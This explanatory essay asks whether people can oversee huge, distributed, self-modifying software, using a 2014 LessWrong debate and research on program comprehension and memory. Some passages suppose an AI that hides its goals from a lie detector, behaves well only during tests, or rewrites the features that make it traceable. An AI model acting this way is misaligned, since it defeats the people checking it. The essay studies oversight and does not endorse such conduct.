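# Can people understand very large, distributed, self-modifying software?

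## The argument and the systems it is about

Software oversight means finding out what a program does and whether it does what it should. A reviewer can read the program's code, look at records of its past runs, and use reports from colleagues or checking tools. For a small program, that is usually enough. People disagree about whether it can be enough for a system that runs a very large number of parts at once on many machines and rewrites its own code as it goes. Some hold that no one can understand such a system as a whole, whatever tools they have. Others answer that no one needs to, because a reviewer can check the properties that matter one at a time.

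A compact version of this dispute took place on LessWrong, a discussion site where people write about AI risk, in the comments under Max Tegmark's *Goal retention discussion with Eliezer* (2014). Tegmark, an MIT physicist, had posted an email from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing since at least 2001 about how to build an AI that stays friendly to people. Yudkowsky was replying to Tegmark's essay *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which questioned whether an AI able to improve its own software would keep the goals its makers gave it. Tegmark argued that people often change their goals as they learn, and that they use contraceptives to get round the "goal" of their genes. He thought a machine that understood itself well might treat its programmed goals the same way.

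If an AI's goals can drift, its makers will want a way to check them. One commenter worried that people could not tell whether an AI was still learning or was already far more capable and hiding it. Another answered that they could look inside the machine and see how it works. A reply said that, past a certain level of complexity, people might look and still not understand what they saw. A sceptic among the commenters gave the limits of the human brain as a reason, and asked readers to imagine "a few million threads running different code asynchronously on distributed hardware, all interacting". If the AI had also built itself through self-modification, the sceptic added, the chances of understanding it by looking at pieces of code would be very low.

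### Two deposits and a missing dollar

A thread is a sequence of steps that a program carries out in order. A simple program has one thread, but other programs have several that run at once and can all read and change the same memory. Similarly, separate programs that share a file can all read and change that file.

The bank account example comes from MIT's *Reading 14* (2026), notes for a course on software construction. The account holds $200, and two cash machines, A and B, each take a one-dollar deposit at about the same moment. A deposit looks like one action to the customer, but the machine carries it out in three steps: it reads the balance, adds one dollar, and writes the result back. The final balance depends on the order in which the two machines' steps happen.

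| Step | B starts after A has finished | B starts while A is still working |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads 200 | A reads 200 |
| 2 | A adds 1 | B reads 200 |
| 3 | A writes 201 | A adds 1 |
| 4 | B reads 201 | B adds 1 |
| 5 | B adds 1 | A writes 201 |
| 6 | B writes 202 | B writes 201 |

In the right-hand column a dollar is missing, although each machine followed its instructions exactly. Each column is an interleaving, one possible order for the steps of several threads, and the number of possible orders grows very fast as threads and steps are added. Programmers call this kind of fault, which appears only in particular orders, a race condition. A reviewer who reads the deposit routine on its own will find nothing wrong with it, because the fault comes from how two running copies of it interact.

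MIT also describes a busier day at the bank, when every cash machine repeatedly deposits a dollar and withdraws it. The balance should end at $200 no matter how many machines take part, but it often does not.

The threads in the sceptic's example run asynchronously, without a shared clock or a fixed order. Their relative timing can differ between runs because it depends on what else the computer is doing, network traffic and which thread the operating system runs next. So the bank might process thousands of paired deposits correctly and lose a dollar on the next pair, with the same code and customers.

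"Distributed hardware" adds a further difficulty. A distributed system is a program spread over machines that communicate by messages and can fail separately. Suppose the bank moves the account onto a computer of its own, so that the cash machines must send it requests. Races survive the move. With one dollar in the account, both machines can ask for the balance, both can receive the answer "one dollar", and both can then send a withdrawal, which leaves the account overdrawn. (The course notes suggest a repair: replace the two messages with a single one that means "withdraw if there is enough".)

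Distributed systems also introduce new faults. Their machines share no memory or clock, as Rutgers' *What Is a Distributed System?* explains, and nobody can observe the state of the whole system at any one instant. Messages can arrive late, twice, out of order or never. If a cash machine sends a one-dollar deposit and gets no reply, it cannot determine whether the account's computer crashed before recording the deposit, crashed after recording it, or is merely slow. Sending the request again may add two dollars to the balance when the customer paid in only one. Waiting longer does not settle the question in an asynchronous network, which Rutgers defines as one with no upper limit on message delay.

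In *distribution*, an email to colleagues, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (1987) half-jokingly defined a distributed system as one in which the failure of a computer you didn't know existed can make your own unusable. This matters to a reviewer, whose list of parts to inspect may be incomplete.

Self-modification is a change that a running system makes to the code or instructions that determine its later behaviour. Programmers have long used mild forms of it, usually for speed, in which a running program overwrites some of its instructions or generates new ones. The bank's software might replace its deposit routine with a faster one that keeps a copy of the balance instead of rereading it each time. If a reviewer studied the old routine in the morning, it might no longer be running by the afternoon. The sceptic had a much stronger case in mind, an AI that had reached its present ability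 by rewriting itself. Yudkowsky's email sketches one way this could happen. The AI starts as a jumble of rules of thumb that alter themselves, and whichever part first learns to reason about code takes over the rest. People would have written little of the resulting program, and perhaps nobody would have read it.

### The argument in order

The sceptic's comments are short and scattered over several replies. In order, they come to this:

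1. A person can grasp only a limited amount of complexity.
2. A system of millions of threads that interact asynchronously across many machines exceeds that amount.
3. Tools help, but a person with the same limit has to judge what the tools report.
4. Self-modification makes such a system harder still to read.
5. Therefore people cannot establish by inspection what such a system is doing.

The first two premises are factual claims about human minds and about software, and much depends on exactly where the limit lies. The argument depends most on the third premise, which is true as stated, since somebody has to read the tool's output and decide what to do about it. But it is still unclear how much of the system that person must understand to judge the output.

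In the bank example, a reviewer wants to know whether any order of steps can lose a dollar. A tool works through every possible order of two deposits and returns the right-hand column of the table. The reviewer then has six short lines to follow, and would have no more if the tool had searched a billion orders. So the reviewer's limited mind does not by itself put the answer out of reach. For the conclusion to follow, the sceptic would also have to show that the questions people care about have no answers short enough to follow, or that people could have no good grounds for trusting the tool that supplied them.

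The phrase "what such a system is doing" is ambiguous. It can mean how the whole system works, well enough to explain and predict it. In that sense, the conclusion follows quite directly from the first two premises. It can also mean whether the system has some stated property, such as never losing a deposit. Property assurance means having good grounds to believe that the system has such a property, without understanding the whole system. The five steps do not rule this out.

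### What the other commenters replied

The commenter who had asked the sceptic "why?" denied that size alone makes a computation too messy to audit. Such systems need not be chaotic, with tiny differences growing into large ones, and some designs let people trace how the machine reached a decision. *The problem with threads* (Lee, 2006), though otherwise pessimistic, supports this view. It blames the difficulty of concurrent programs on the abstractions programmers had adopted, and argues that they could adopt more predictable ones. The bank's single "withdraw if there is enough" message is a small example of a design that removes a race.

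The fourth premise makes a hard task harder, but it matters more as an objection to the reply about design. A good design helps only while it stays in place, and a system that can rewrite itself can also rewrite whatever made it traceable, unless its makers have found a way to prevent that.

The same commenter then explained that people would not read the code by hand, but would use tools that do not improve themselves to check whether it had the properties they cared about. The tools would be theorem provers, which construct or check mathematical proofs, including proofs about code; checkers that give probable rather than certain answers; and sandboxes, closed environments where a program can run without affecting anything outside. The system might also have to produce traces, or records of its runs, for auditors to sample. The sceptic doubted that a complete trace of a few million interacting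 threads meant anything definite, and repeated that "you still have a human brain at the end of the line".

One reply was that all the alternative strategies also depend, in the end, on a human brain. That seems right, since makers who try to give an AI the correct goals from the outset, and never look inside it again, still depend on someone's judgement that the goals are correct and that the code pursues them. The third premise therefore cannot be a reason to prefer another safeguard to inspection, though it could still be a reason to think that every safeguard is weaker than people hope.

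### A system with something to hide

In the bank example, the dollar was lost by accident, but late in the exchange the discussion turned to a system that conceals things on purpose. The defender of inspection asked the others to suppose they had an accurate lie detector and could question the AI about its highest goal. In reply, the sceptic suggested giving the detector to someone with an IQ of 60 and seeing how well that person could use it to uncover what someone with an IQ of 150 wants to hide.

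The scores are only an illustration, but the objection is new. It would apply even to a small program running on one machine, because it doesn't depend on threads or size. A lie detector tests only the statements it is given, so the examiner still has to think of the right question and notice what a true answer leaves out. If a program at the bank skimmed money from deposits and put it back before each nightly audit, the true answer to "Do the accounts balance tonight?" would be yes.

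How far this argument applies depends on what the reviewer is trying to find out. If the reviewer can state a property exactly, and a tool can prove that it holds in every state the program can reach, then the program's cleverness makes no difference, as long as the proof covers the code that actually runs. But for open questions about the program's intentions and abilities, no one has an exact statement of what to look for, and how much the reviewer finds depends on the reviewer's own intelligence.

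### Readable code, learned numbers and fleets of agents

The commenters of 2014 assumed that the AI would consist of code and that people could read any small piece of it. One suggested that a clever enough machine might make its code unreadable to people by writing directly in binary. Another pointed out that software can turn binary back into assembly language, a written form of a processor's instructions, which people can understand, "though not in large quantities". In this view, the obstacle is the amount of code and how its pieces affect one another.

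A neural network, the kind of program behind today's leading AI models, is hard to read for a different reason. The code that runs it can be short and consists largely of instructions to multiply and add. The network's behaviour is determined by the numbers used in those calculations, often billions of them, which a training process has adjusted little by little until the outputs came out right. If the bank used a network to approve withdrawals, a reviewer could read all of its code in an afternoon and still not know whether it would approve a withdrawal from an empty account, because no line of the code deals with empty accounts. Running the network on a single thread, in a fixed order, would not make it any easier to understand.

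Even developers often find it hard to predict how general-purpose models acquire new abilities and why they behave in certain ways, according to a passage from the second International AI Safety Report quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*. So the sceptic's conclusion may well hold for such models, but the second premise would need different support, since interleavings and lost messages are not what makes them hard to understand. A network also doesn't count as self-modifying merely because training shaped it, since developers usually train it beforehand and its numbers then stay fixed while it is in use.

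Fleets of AI agents combine the two pictures. An agent is a program that repeatedly gets its next action from a model and carries it out, by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many agents working at once make up an ordinary distributed system, with the usual faults. If two agents open the same file, change their own copies and save them, one set of changes can be wiped out, just as the cash machines wiped out a deposit. Inside each agent, the choice of what to do comes from learned numbers. Agents often write their messages and notes in plain language, which is easier to read than code or numbers, but a reviewer still has to check whether a note about an action is accurate. An agent can also modify itself in the full sense, without any change to the model's numbers, by editing its own standing instructions or the code of the tools it uses.

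## What it means to understand a program

The LessWrong commenters argued about whether people could understand a huge program, but they didn't say what they would count as understanding. At least four things could qualify. A person might be able to follow each step the program takes. They might have a mental model of the program that lets them explain and predict its behaviour. They might be able to answer any question about it, using notes or tools if necessary. Or they might have only property assurance, which is justified confidence that the program has one particular property. People often have one of these without another, so an argument that rules out one may not rule out the others.

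### The order of withdrawals

Suppose the bank runs a short routine every night on a customer's withdrawals. The routine compares each amount with the next, swaps the two if the second is larger, and repeats this until it can go through the whole list without a swap. A patient reader can work out by hand that the list 20, 190, 30, 40 becomes 190, 40, 30, 20. The reader could do this for any other list and never notice that the routine always sorts the amounts from largest to smallest.

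A reader can notice that the program sorts the withdrawals without knowing why the bank wants them sorted. Suppose the bank processes withdrawals in the order of the list and charges a fee for each one that leaves the balance below zero. The account holds $200. If the bank goes from smallest to largest, the customer pays one fee, for the $190 withdrawal. If it goes from largest to smallest, only $10 remains after the first withdrawal, and the customer pays three fees. The sorting routine contains no mention of fees, so a reviewer could follow every step and miss its purpose.

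Following steps also takes time. A processor can carry out a billion simple steps in a second. A person who checked one step per second, without sleeping, would need almost 32 years to finish.

A mental model saves most of that work, but how good the model has to be depends on what its owner wants to do. Rosenberg (1980), in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, an MIT master's thesis, gives the example of an airline reservation system that is clear to the clerks who use it every day but incomprehensible to the analysts who try to modify it. Rosenberg therefore argued that incomprehensibility depends on who is judging the system and by what criteria, as well as on the system itself.

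A mental model can leave out how a program's parts interact, which matters for the sceptic's argument. Wyrich (2023), in *Source Code Comprehension*, describes a distinction that Littman and colleagues drew in the 1980s. A programmer with a weak mental model knows what the parts of a program do, and one with a strong model also knows how the parts affect one another while the program runs. Littman and colleagues asked programmers to modify a 250-line program that kept personnel records. Some traced the flow of data between its subroutines, while others read only what they thought they needed. Those who traced the data flow did better. At the bank, a person with a weak model would know about the sorting and about the fees, but wouldn't connect them.

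Answering questions on demand is different again, because the person doesn't need to know the answer beforehand. *What computers shouldn't do*, a lecture slide from the University of St Andrews, uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Someone may know how Deep Blue works and still not know why it made a particular move against Kasparov. Its engineers could, in principle, repeat the calculation and record every position the machine examined. They could use that record to answer some questions quickly, such as which reply the machine predicted. But the only complete answer to why it didn't take a pawn may be millions of positions long. Nobody can give a usable answer to every question about a large program, and a reviewer's success depends a lot on which questions come up.

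Finally, suppose an automatic optimiser has rewritten the bank's software into fast code that none of the staff can explain, and a proof checker has confirmed that it never crashes. The staff have property assurance and almost nothing else. They are right to rely on the program not to crash, but the proof gives them no reason to think it takes money from the right accounts.

### Naur's theory in the programmers' heads

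The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur set a much higher standard in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, and that code and documents are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

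According to Naur, programmers who have the theory of a program can do three things that its documents don't equip anyone else to do. They can say which part of the world each piece of code deals with, as someone at the bank might connect the sorting routine to the fees. They can justify why each piece is the way it is. They can also see how a requested change resembles what the program already does. Naur thought nobody could reduce this last ability to rules, because people recognise such similarities the way they recognise faces or tunes, without stated criteria.

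One of his two cases concerns a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. Group A had written a good compiler, and group B wanted to extend it for a slightly larger language and a different computer. Group B was highly motivated and had the full annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from group A. Even so, in several major cases it proposed additions that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documents. Members of group A spotted the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but the many additions had made it ineffective.

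The other case is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for several years. They relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other documentation that would help. Programmers at the customers' sites had the documentation and the producer's full guidance, yet regularly ran into difficulties that the first group could easily resolve.

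Naur concluded from this that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running and producing useful results. He called re-establishing the theory from the documents alone "strictly impossible". New programmers have to work alongside people who already have the theory, much as a music student works with a teacher.

The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. Naur had two cases, from his own experience or that of people he knew, and in neither did anyone try to recover a theory from documents alone. He also softened the claim a few lines later, writing that revival is at best costly and may produce a theory different from the original. He compared this kind of knowledge to recognising faces, which phones now do using learned numbers. That fits his view that nobody can state the criteria, but not his view that such knowledge is inseparable from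 human beings.

Naur was also writing about people who have to change a program, while a reviewer may only have to judge it. Group B got the compiler it wanted. Group A objected to the proposed patches because they would ruin a powerful and simple design. Naur says that programmers can usually make a given change in many ways, "all correct", which differ in how well they fit the theory. So a program can lose its theory and still have the properties that a reviewer cares about, at least until someone alters it.

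The sceptic's AI would be a harder case than either of Naur's. People lose track of ordinary programs gradually, and some programmers now speak of "cognitive debt" when a team's code grows beyond what the team understands. But if a system wrote most of its own code, perhaps nobody ever had the theory of it. Naur's advice for dead programs was to discard the text and let a new team solve the problem from scratch, which doesn't help a reviewer who has to judge the system that is running.

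### Weizenbaum's patchworks

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who supervised Rosenberg's thesis, cared less about what the programmers had in their heads than about whether a program rests on a theory that people can state and dispute (*On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, 1972). One of his examples was Mathlab, a program that did applied mathematics. If a user thinks that Mathlab has given a wrong answer, and there is no programming error, then the user disagrees with a specific mathematical theory and can argue about that. Weizenbaum contrasted Mathlab with many programs that governments and armies relied on, such as the systems that selected targets in Vietnam. He described these programs as "enormous patchworks of programming techniques", with no theory that a critic of their output could dispute.

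Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) has a chapter on incomprehensible programs. Large teams build such programs over years, and many of the original programmers have left by the time an organisation depends on the system. Weizenbaum concluded that people then act on decisions whose rules nobody knows any longer, and that they are afraid to change the system substantially because they might break it beyond repair, so it can only grow.

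Weizenbaum thought it was normal for people to write programs they don't understand. In a passage of the book that Natalie quotes in a blog post, he rejected the belief that people can program only what they thoroughly understand, and described programming as largely experimental. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had called much the same belief a "superstition" in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas* (1967). Minsky was more cheerful about programming without full understanding, but he too warned that programmers who keep adding half-understood patches lose the ability to predict what the program will do.

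Weizenbaum's test is in one way easier to pass than Naur's. A user of Mathlab can dispute an answer without having read any of the code, so a very large program could pass if people could check its results against a theory outside the program. A neural network that approves withdrawals would fail even if it were small, unless someone could say what theory of creditworthiness it applied.

Rosenberg connected the problem with trust. People who use a complex system must often either do the computer's work themselves or accept its output uncritically. Rosenberg thought that when they accept it, they pass from reliance to "unjustified trust". That may fairly describe a patchwork that nobody has checked, but it is less clear that trust without understanding is always unjustified. Philosophers have argued about this for decades.

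### Opaque calculations and a proof too long to read

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, defined the problem precisely in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009). He called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of it that bears on whether its result deserves belief. The process is *essentially* opaque to them if, given their nature, they could never know all of those elements. Humphreys was writing about scientific simulations, such as climate models, whose steps are too many and too fast for anyone to inspect.

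The system in the sceptic's example is surely opaque in this sense to anyone who wants to explain everything it does. But the definition depends on which elements are relevant, and that depends on the question. If a reviewer wants to know whether the bank can lose a dollar, and only one small program can write to the account, most of the bank's software may be irrelevant. The reviewer would still need good reason to believe that nothing else can write to the account.

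In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek replied to Humphreys that even if some computations are essentially opaque, people can be justified in believing the results when the method is reliable. Evidence of reliability includes tests against known cases and a record of past success. This is a reasonable account of why people trust weather forecasts. It works less well for a system that rewrites itself, because the record belongs to earlier versions, or for a system that might behave well only during tests.

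Mathematicians had already faced a version of this problem with the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions with a common border always differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They supposed that some maps need five colours, and showed that the smallest such map must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a list of well over a thousand. For each arrangement, a computer confirmed that one could replace the map with a smaller one, and turn any four-colouring of the smaller map into a four-colouring of the original. Since every smaller map has a four-colouring, the original must have one too, which is a contradiction. The computation took more than a thousand hours, and no one could check it by hand.

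In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians could mean by proof. Earlier proofs had been surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could go through them and check them. A crucial step in this one was a report of a computer's results, which Tymoczko compared to an experiment. He accepted the theorem but claimed that people knew it partly on empirical grounds, as they know results in physics.

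Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, and doesn't affect whether it is one. The same year, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that mathematicians had always relied on calculations, and on the empirical belief that whoever did them had done them properly. These replies seem right but incomplete. A mathematician who accepts a colleague's forty-page calculation without reading it is also trusting a process they haven't inspected. But computers made the unread part much longer, which gave people more reason to ask what could have gone wrong in it.

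In 2005, Georges Gonthier used a proof assistant called Coq to check the whole proof of the four colour theorem, including the part done by computer. A sceptical reader now has to trust the statement of the theorem, a fairly small program that checks each logical step, and the machine it runs on. This is a strong case of property assurance, but it doesn't give anyone a short explanation of why four colours are enough, which many mathematicians had hoped a proof would provide.

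A map theorem is easier to state than what most software should do. It fits in one sentence, and everyone agrees on what it means. Stating exactly what "the bank treats its customers properly" means would take many pages, and those pages could still leave out the order in which the bank processes withdrawals.

### How researchers test for understanding

Researchers can't directly observe a programmer's theory or mental model of a program. Some record eye movements or brain activity, but most set a task and assume that people who do it well have understood the code. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) reviewed 95 studies from 1979 to 2019 in which people had to work out the meaning of code from the lines themselves. Participants answered questions about the code in 33 of the studies, worked out what a program would print in 26, and summarised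 code in 22. Far fewer studies required them to find a bug or extend the program. Most papers counted correct answers, and many also timed the participants.

A correct answer to a question about a program may show very little understanding of it. Feitelson (2021) points out in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* that people can work out what a program prints by carrying out its instructions one at a time, as a machine would. Someone who did this with the sorting routine would get full marks without realising that it sorts. Experimenters can make this harder by taking the code away before they ask the question. The options in one study of how well people remember names included "full pathname", "full mathname" and "full pathnum", so anyone who knew what a path name was could guess the answer. People can also find some kinds of bug with a superficial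 scan, without learning what the code is for.

Some bugs in a large system take more understanding to find than others. A reviewer can at least see a line that is wrong, but has to know what the program is supposed to do to notice that a necessary check is missing.

Participants can also give wrong answers for reasons that have little to do with how complicated the code is. Avidan and Feitelson showed people six real functions from software libraries, either with their original variable names or with the names replaced by a, b, c and so on. In three of the functions, replacing the names made no significant difference to how long people took. Several participants made mistakes, all in versions with the original names, which had apparently misled them.

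So it isn't surprising that, as Wyrich reports, different measures of comprehension mostly don't correlate with one another. He complains that researchers have never agreed on a definition, so in practice comprehension means whatever the task measures. He defines it as both the attempt to infer the meaning of code and the degree of success. The meaning can include what the code does, what it should do and what its author intended. A person could score well on the first and badly on the other two, like the reader who sorts withdrawals by hand.

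The experiments are also a poor guide to large systems. Most use short pieces of code, because participants have perhaps an hour. Wyrich and colleagues mention one study with snippets of 3 to 24 lines and another whose designers thought 50 to 100 lines ideal. Twelve studies deliberately left out features that would add mental effort. The review counts recursion and non-deterministic code, whose behaviour can vary from run to run, among such features. Leaving them out makes sense for measuring the effect of variable names, but it removes what the sceptic was worried about. The review also leaves out studies in which people start from documentation or knowledge of the subject, as they often do with large programs.

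Feitelson describes some exceptions, including an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which graduate students added features to programs of up to about 100,000 lines, and observations of professionals working on full systems. He considers understanding a whole system quite different from understanding a small amount of code. But even 100,000 lines is small compared with the sceptic's example. Experimenters also tend to treat helpful tools as a nuisance, because a participant who uses one may not need to understand the code. For the dispute about oversight, though, one would mainly want to know what people can find out with good tools.

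### Which meaning the argument needs

The sceptic's argument uses more than one of the four meanings, and it changes between them partway through.

| Step in the argument | What "understand" has to mean |
|---|---|
| A person can grasp only so much complexity | Following the steps in the time available, or holding a mental model |
| Millions of interacting threads exceed that amount | The same |
| A person with the same limit judges what the tools report | Answering a question with a tool's help, or having property assurance |
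| Self-modification makes the system harder to read | Keeping a mental model up to date; it threatens property assurance only if the change undoes the grounds for it |
| People cannot establish by inspection what the system is doing | All four |

If understanding means following every step, the conclusion is almost certainly true, as the arithmetic about one second of processor time shows. The case for it is also strong if understanding means having a mental model of the whole system that is detailed enough to predict how its parts will interact. The conclusion is more open to dispute under the other two meanings, because a short answer from a trusted tool may be enough, as it now is for the four-colour theorem.

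The sceptic can still reasonably reply that somebody has to choose the questions, as with the lie detector, and Naur thought that only a person who understands the surrounding world can decide what is relevant. At the bank, a tool could easily prove that the routine sorts every list correctly. But a reviewer would already need some idea of how the order of withdrawals affects the fees to ask whether the sorting costs customers money.

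## How much code a person can hold in mind and review

The sceptic's first premise, that a person can grasp only so much complexity, covers two limits. People can think about only a few things at once, and they can take in new material only so fast. More time or more reviewers would help with the second limit, since people can divide up the reading, but not with a question that one person has to consider all at once.

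### Four items or seven

Working memory is the mental workspace where people hold information for a few seconds while they use it. George Miller suggested in 1956 that people can hold about seven items there. Nelson Cowan reviewed the later evidence in 2001 and put the usual figure at about four, within a range of three to five. Both were counting chunks, which are groups of items that a person remembers as single units because they have learned the pattern. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan, 2026) gives the example of IBM, which anyone who knows the company can remember as one chunk instead of three letters.

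Much of the evidence for four comes from a simple task. A person briefly sees N coloured squares, then a blank screen, then the squares again with one of them marked, and has to say whether the marked square has changed colour. Suppose the person remembers k of the squares and guesses about the rest, answering "changed" with probability g. The chance of spotting a real change (H) and the chance of correctly reporting no change (C) are then:

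H = k/N + (1 − k/N) × g

C = k/N + (1 − k/N) × (1 − g)

Adding the two equations cancels the guessing term and gives k = N × (H + C − 1). If someone sees eight squares, spots 70% of the changes and is right 80% of the time when nothing has changed, k is 8 × (0.7 + 0.8 − 1) = 4.

Other tasks give higher estimates. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compared the squares task with one that usually gives an estimate of six or seven items. In that task, people learn to press a different key for each of nine visual features, such as "red" or "square", and then see figures that combine up to eight features. People who did well on one task tended to do well on the other, and the second gave an estimate about one item higher. Morra and colleagues think that both tasks measure the same capacity, and that people doing the squares task use one unit of it to keep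 the procedure active. They also found that people remembered more squares when they had five seconds to look, probably because they had time to regroup them.

Whether a person can hold four items in mind or seven makes little difference to an argument about millions of threads. The amount of memory taken up by the procedure may matter more. If this effect carries over to reading code, a reviewer who has to remember what to check for can hold less of the code in mind.

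### When everything depends on everything else

Remembering four squares is easier than working out how four things affect one another. Halford, Baker, McCredden and colleagues (2005) tested the harder skill in *How many variables can humans process?*. They gave 30 academics problems that each paired a set of bar graphs with an incomplete written description of how some made-up variables interacted. The academics, who were used to reading this kind of data, completed the description to match the graphs. The experimenters timed them and asked how confident they were in each answer.

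The problems involved between two and five variables. Suppose a bar graph shows that a bank's customers pay higher fees online than at a branch, which is one comparison between two bars. If the gap is wider for new customers than for old ones, there is a two-way interaction. If the difference between those gaps is larger at weekends, the interaction is three-way, and if that weekend increase is larger for business accounts than for personal ones, it is four-way. With two possible values for each variable, the reader has 16 bars to compare for four variables and 32 for five.

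Participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones. With five-way interactions they did no better than chance. Their confidence fell too. According to the press release *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), participants said things like "I kept losing information" after the harder problems.

People can usually avoid this kind of overload by breaking a problem up. In the press release's example, a baker treats creaming the butter, sugar and egg together as one step rather than thinking about each ingredient. Halford and colleagues chose interactions because they are hard to break up this way. Nobody can work out "the gap between online and branch fees" first and then put it aside, because the gap differs for each combination of the other variables. The variables were also fictitious, so participants had no familiar patterns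 to use as chunks.

Halford and colleagues concluded that a structure of four variables is at the limit of what people can process. Halford went further in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), saying that people couldn't understand a five-dimensional world. That seems too strong, because mathematicians regularly prove theorems about five-dimensional spaces by writing equations and working on a few terms at a time. The group's experiment is good evidence about how much people can take in at once, but it used only one kind of problem and doesn't show what people can work out on paper.

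The lost deposit at the bank involves five changing quantities: the stored balance, each cash machine's copy of it, and how far each machine has got. Few people could follow all five in their heads, but the six-step table is easy to read because each step changes only a little and the page records the rest. So the limit on what people can hold in mind matters most for questions that nobody can lay out in this way.

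Halford also worried that, while some overloaded workers stop, others may simplify the task by ignoring part of it and so make the wrong decision. A reviewer who approves the deposit routine after checking it on its own has simplified the task in this way.

### Chess masters and shuffled programs

Most skilled work is possible despite the limit of about four chunks only because chunks can grow. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon let a chess master, a good amateur and a beginner look at a position from a real game for five seconds and then reconstruct it on an empty board. On the first attempt the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces were set out at random, the master's advantage disappeared. The master apparently had an ordinary memory, but had learned thousands of common groups of pieces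 and could remember each group as one chunk.

This study had only three players, but researchers found much the same thing among programmers. Experienced programmers remembered far more of a normal program than novices did, but lost most or all of that advantage when the lines were in random order. Ben Shneiderman reported this for FORTRAN programs in 1976, and McKeithen and colleagues did for ALGOL programs in 1981.

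Expertise lets a person consider more code at once, as long as the code follows patterns the person knows. This helps with ordinary software, because its authors and reviewers learned the same conventions. It would help less with code that an automatic optimiser had rearranged for speed, or with a system that had developed its own conventions.

Chunks also hide their contents. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan compare a chunk in working memory to a pointer, which in a computer is the stored address of the full information. Holding the chunk takes one pointer, but unpacking it may take one for every item inside. An experienced programmer who sees an instruction to add a dollar to the balance will probably read it as "deposit a dollar" and move on. The race condition is inside that chunk, between reading the balance and writing it back. To find it, the programmer has to unpack a step that years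 of practice have made easy to skip.

### Ten bits per second

The second limit is speed. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. One of its examples is a typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, which is ten keystrokes a second at five characters to a word. Each keystroke carries about one bit, because letters in ordinary English are easy to predict from the ones before. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and that choosing among 1,000 possibilities takes about 10 bits.

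The two researchers drew on earlier studies and ran no new experiments. In Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, Zheng said she looked through a century of studies because she didn't believe the number, but it kept coming out about the same. The senses, by comparison, take in roughly a billion bits per second.

The estimate counts only differences that affect the outcome of a task. For example, it counts which key a person presses, but not how hard (Jiang, *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, 2026). The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected to this restriction. He called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", but said that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). Reviewing code is mostly a conscious task, so his objection doesn't imply a higher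 rate for reviewers, although an expert may recognise familiar patterns without much conscious effort.

Reading also seems to be faster than typing. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) cite rates of 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and about 39 for speech, but warn that such estimates are accurate only to within about a factor of ten.

As a rough calculation, suppose a typical line of code has 30 characters and each carries one bit, as in English. At 10 bits per second, a person would take in a line every three seconds, or 1,200 lines an hour. At the reading rates, they would take in roughly 3,000 to 5,500. Careful reviewers go far more slowly, so they must spend most of their time working out what the code does. The bits-per-second estimate is a poor guide to how long that takes.

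### Two hundred lines an hour

In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) controlled for differences in developers' ability and found that those who reviewed their work more slowly removed a larger share of the defects. They analysed two data sets, of 371 and 246 programs, from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which developers review their own work and log their time and mistakes.

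The method recommended reviewing no more than 200 lines of code an hour. Kemerer and Paulk found this rate effective, with individual reviews catching more than half of the defects, but a reviewer who keeps to it can still miss almost half of them. The programs were also short, and the reviewers had written them themselves, so they already had a mental model of the code. Someone new to a large system would presumably need longer.

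Advice from industry allows a faster pace. An article on CMCrossroads, based on a large study of code reviews, recommends a maximum of about 400 to 500 lines an hour, with no more than 400 lines at a time and sessions of at most an hour. Above 1,000 lines an hour, according to the article, the reviewer probably isn't looking at the code at all. A blog post by Conley quotes a similar finding that reviewers who went faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases.

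Faster reviews may find fewer defects partly because people read simple code quickly, and simple code has fewer defects to find. Kemerer and Paulk's analysis is more convincing because they looked at the share of defects removed and tried to rule out other causes. Two hundred lines an hour is a reasonable figure for estimating how long careful reading takes, though it is not a universal constant.

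### Half a million lines in 11 days

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun, a popular program for running and packaging JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), the original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and the work took 11 days from start to merge. Up to about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude model worked at once, and together they wrote up to about 1,300 lines a minute.

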